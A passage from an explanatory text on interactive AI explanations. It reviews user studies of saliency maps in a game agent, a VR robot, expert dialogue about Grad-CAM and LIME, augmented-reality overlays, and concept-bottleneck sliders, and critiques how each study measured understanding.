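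At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. People who saw both maps and bars did significantly better than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Maps may have helped a little, but the evidence for bars is stronger.

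The maps and the bars may also have drawn participants' attention to different things. The agent predicted penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, a flaw left over from its training. Eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen maps. If half of all participants saw maps, ten or more of these 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the maps helped people notice the change.

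Describing the agent better did not clearly help people predict its decisions. The share of correct predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved as the game went on.

### A robot in virtual reality

With robots, an explanation can appear in the space where the machine is moving. In *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a simulated robot drive towards a goal among furniture and other obstacles. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner, and its network takes 15 of them as input, one for each direction. The attribution scores are the gradient of the robot's forward speed with respect to these distances.

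An object's outline in the headset gets thicker as its score increases, so the viewer doesn't have to match a chart of 15 numbers to the room. The outlines change as the robot moves, so the display handles timing better than a printed map. But the designers still chose what the scores measure, which is how the obstacles affect forward speed. The outlines don't explain why the robot turned left, and since the software drops the sign of the gradient, they don't show whether an object makes the robot speed up or slow down. The software also rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 at every moment, so an obstacle can get the thickest outline even when no obstacle has much effect.

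Participants watched 48 short scenes with the outlines, the laser beams, both or neither. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds, and participants then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. They did significantly better with the outlines. However, de Heuvel and colleagues took the correct ranking from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines, so someone who saw the thickest line around a chair and ranked the chair first would be right without knowing anything else about the robot. The experiment therefore shows that people can read the display, but not that they understand the robot. Researchers could test their understanding by asking them to predict where the robot will go in a new room.

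Participants also reported being more aware of the robot's behaviour with the outlines, and seeing the laser beams made the robot seem more predictable. However, they only watched from a fixed position and did not have to share the space with the robot, question it or correct it.

### A conversation about a map

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that let people ask questions. They recruited 120 students and staff at a university, most of them from outside engineering, and measured how well the participants could use saliency maps before and after a conversation. The participants believed they were chatting with a computer system, but a human expert was typing the answers.

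The test had five images. For each one, three networks gave the same label, and participants had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new images. Since the labels were identical, only the maps could guide the choice. Half of the participants saw Grad-CAM maps and half saw LIME maps. In each half, some talked to the expert about a different image, while the others spent 15 minutes reading the explanation by themselves. These were the average shares of correct choices:

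| Maps | Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |

Guessing among three networks would give 33%, so the LIME maps initially helped people very little. Conversation raised scores by about half a question out of five for Grad-CAM and three-quarters of a question for LIME.

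People did well with Grad-CAM before they talked to anyone, yet they rated their understanding of it only slightly above the middle of a seven-point scale. They could apparently pick the most sensible map without knowing how the method worked. This fits the finding that people need no special expertise to see which part of an image a map marks.

This was easier because Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the better network also had the more sensible map. They wanted to test whether people understand maps that contain useful information. For such images, it is enough to choose the map that covers several parts of the animal and leaves out the background. An expert can teach this simple rule in a few minutes, but it would fail for an accurate network whose maps look strange, or for a poor network whose maps look good. Trust in the explanations also rose by about 0.8 points on the seven-point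 scale after a conversation, but the researchers did not test whether the extra trust was justified.

The 397 questions that participants asked are informative in their own right:

| Topic | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of explanation methods | What the limitations of Grad-CAM are | 95 |
| How the methods work | Why LIME does not highlight the whole leopard | 91 |
| Basics of machine learning | What a deep learning model is | 85 |
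| Uses and accuracy of models | Where people use this classifier in practice | 68 |
| Other explanations | What would happen with both fish and humans in the image | 42 |
| Reading the picture | What red and blue mean | 16 |

Only the 42 questions about other explanations clearly ask for something beyond the map, such as a comparison with another method or an explanation of a different prediction. Most of the rest have general answers that would fit on an information sheet. The comparison group had no such sheet and spent the extra time with the original explanation. The experiment therefore shows that answering people's questions helps, but it doesn't show that the answers have to come in a conversation.

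Zhang and colleagues would reply that nobody could have written the right sheet in advance, since participants' questions often surprised the researchers. Several people thought a heatmap showed the temperature of the objects in the photograph. One asked how the system could measure heat when the animal gives off none. Others thought LIME was the classifier. One sentence on a sheet can correct either mistake, but somebody first has to discover that people make it, and conversations are a good way to find out.

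### Software that answers questions

A human expert can't answer questions about every map, so researchers would like software to do it. Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier dialogue systems, one for scientific writing and one for predictions such as the risk of diabetes. Both relied on templates and could handle only requests that their designers had foreseen.

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* proposes a more flexible design. One part of the system works out what the user is asking, another chooses and runs an explanation method, a third writes the reply, and a screen shows the result. In an invented example, a doctor asks why a model predicted a high risk of lung cancer for certain women over 65. The system reports that smoking and living in a large city mattered most. When the doctor says the city is a surprise, the system changes that feature for each of 15 women and reports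 that the prediction flips for four of them.

This second answer, which a static explanation can't give, is also better evidence than the first, because it comes from running the model again on altered inputs, as in the test with the source tag and the Ferrari. But the example uses a table of named features. With a photograph, the system would have to find a cow's horns before it could remove them, and removing them would raise the usual problems about what to put in their place.

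Language models can now write fluent answers to almost any question about a map, but fluency makes errors harder to notice. The map may misrepresent the classifier, and the text may misrepresent the map or add a reason that the map doesn't contain. Suppose a map highlights a cow's head and the language model writes that the classifier recognised the horns. The highlighted area also includes the ears and the muzzle, so the map doesn't support that claim. The human expert in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could have pointed this out. Software could do so reliably only if it tested the claim on the classifier, for example by hiding the horns and checking how the score changes.

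In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that when earlier systems use a language model to explain what another AI system is doing, the text comes from a separate model and is not guaranteed to be faithful to the one it describes. They asked six users, nearly all experienced in machine learning, whether they would like such text alongside saliency maps, and most said no. One expected a language model to "try to find issues where there are not", and several worried about clutter. Two thought text could be a useful addition, one of them mainly for people without a technical background.

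In the interviews for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, 24 of the 26 practitioners wanted a dialogue system to state how accurate its explanations are. No general method can measure this accuracy, as the disagreements between faithfulness tests show. A system could at least report which experiment it ran and the result.

### Walking around the object

Another way to make maps interactive is to let people change the input. Stanescu and colleagues built a system for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. An object-detection program analyses the headset's camera image, and LayerCAM computes a map for one class about four times a second. The headset displays the map as red points on the objects.

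In one of their examples, a user looking for tins of beans in a cupboard also sees red points on a tin of pet food. She can walk around the tin, turn it, cover its label with her hand or move it away, and watch how the detections and points change. Covering the label repeats the occlusion test with a real hand in a real scene, so the altered image is one the camera might well capture in ordinary use.

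This answers much of the argument from interaction. The user decides what to try and sees the result almost immediately. She still has to choose which class the map explains, and she can't immediately change how the detector behaves, although the system can record and label images for retraining it later.

Sixteen people with a background in AI compared the headset display with ordinary saliency maps laid over recorded photographs. Thirteen preferred the headset (p = 0.021), but participants also found it more demanding, with an average workload rating of 8.0 compared with 6.2 for the photographs. People who were used to augmented reality reported a lower workload, so some of the extra effort may disappear with practice. Ratings of usability and trust did not differ significantly.

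The interviews suggest why trust did not change. Some participants trusted the detector more because they now knew when it failed, while another trusted it less after discovering more problems. Both reactions can be sensible, and they cancel out in an average.

Stanescu and colleagues measured only participants' opinions. They did not ask participants to predict the detector's next mistake or count the faults they found, so the study does not show whether the headset improves understanding. Participants called it engaging, but people can enjoy an explanation without learning much from it. The headset display also differed from the flat, recorded photographs in several ways at once, since it was live, three-dimensional and free to explore. A live video with maps on an ordinary screen might have worked just as well.

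### Correcting the model

The most direct reply a person can give to a map is a correction. Suppose a developer sees that a classifier recognises cows by the grass and marks the grass as irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to use such feedback in training. One is to add new examples, such as cows on sand. The other is to add a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. In a simplified form of a penalty that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, the loss becomes

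$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{i} A_i \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ measures the errors in the labels, $A_i$ is 1 for every pixel the developer has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the others, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction. Suppose the label error is 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the gradients at two grass pixels are 3 and −1. The loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1.2. If training reduces the gradients to 1 and 0, the loss falls to 0.5 even if the label error doubles to 0.4. The classifier then has a reason to use the cow instead, at some cost in accuracy on photographs where the grass was a reliable clue.

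When a developer uses the map to correct a classifier, the map's weaknesses affect the training. The penalty only makes the gradient small at the grass. The gradient is also zero where the score has levelled off, as with the tiger cat's striped fur, so a classifier could satisfy the penalty and still need the grass. To confirm that the correction worked, the developer has to replace the grass and check the output. The person giving the correction can also be wrong, for instance by ruling out part of an X-ray that does contain signs of disease. According to Zhang and colleagues, these methods are aimed at machine-learning practitioners who can understand and use the explanations well.

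Concept bottleneck models let people correct a single output without retraining the model. Since these models compute their answers from named concepts, software can provide a slider for each concept. A doctor who disagrees that a skin lesion is scaly can move the "scaly" slider to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested these sliders with and without saliency maps.

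In the first of two studies, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. All had sliders, and half also had saliency maps. Those with maps were right 81.7% of the time and those without 75.0%, a difference of four diagnoses out of 60 that could easily be chance (p = 0.09 in a one-sided test for a benefit). Both groups were more accurate than the model, which was right on 70% of these images, but the study did not measure how accurate the doctors were alone.

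Doctors with maps moved the sliders 11 times, compared with 82 for those without. Furby and colleagues suggest that the maps had already given these doctors some of the insight that the others sought from the sliders. That is possible, but two participants accounted for well over half of all the slider movements, so the difference may reflect a few people's habits.

In the second study, 104 people without professional experience played blackjack with advice from a model. The accurate version of the model was right on 98.9% of test examples and the less accurate version on 81.3%. Here the concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total in the player's hand, and a correct move was the one recommended by a strategy guide. Participants made the following shares of correct moves:

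| What participants had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, did not use sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, used sliders | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and maps, did not use sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, sliders and maps, used sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Seeing the concepts helped significantly compared with advice alone (p = 0.042). Using the sliders had no significant benefit, although the figures for the less accurate model look promising. Only 23 of the 52 participants who had the sliders chose to use them, and those 23 may already have been more careful players. They also agreed with the model more often, which helps only when the model is right, so Furby and colleagues warn of over-reliance.

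Across both studies, only 43 of the 336 adjustments people made to the sliders changed the model's answer. When the inventors of concept bottleneck models had a program replace wrong concepts with correct ones, the models' answers improved. In these studies, people's adjustments usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the answers, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the concepts people consider important and the weight the model gives them. It may also be partly because many adjustments were experiments rather than attempts to make the answer more accurate. The researchers classified 205 of the 336 as attempts to explore the model or expressions of uncertainty about a concept.
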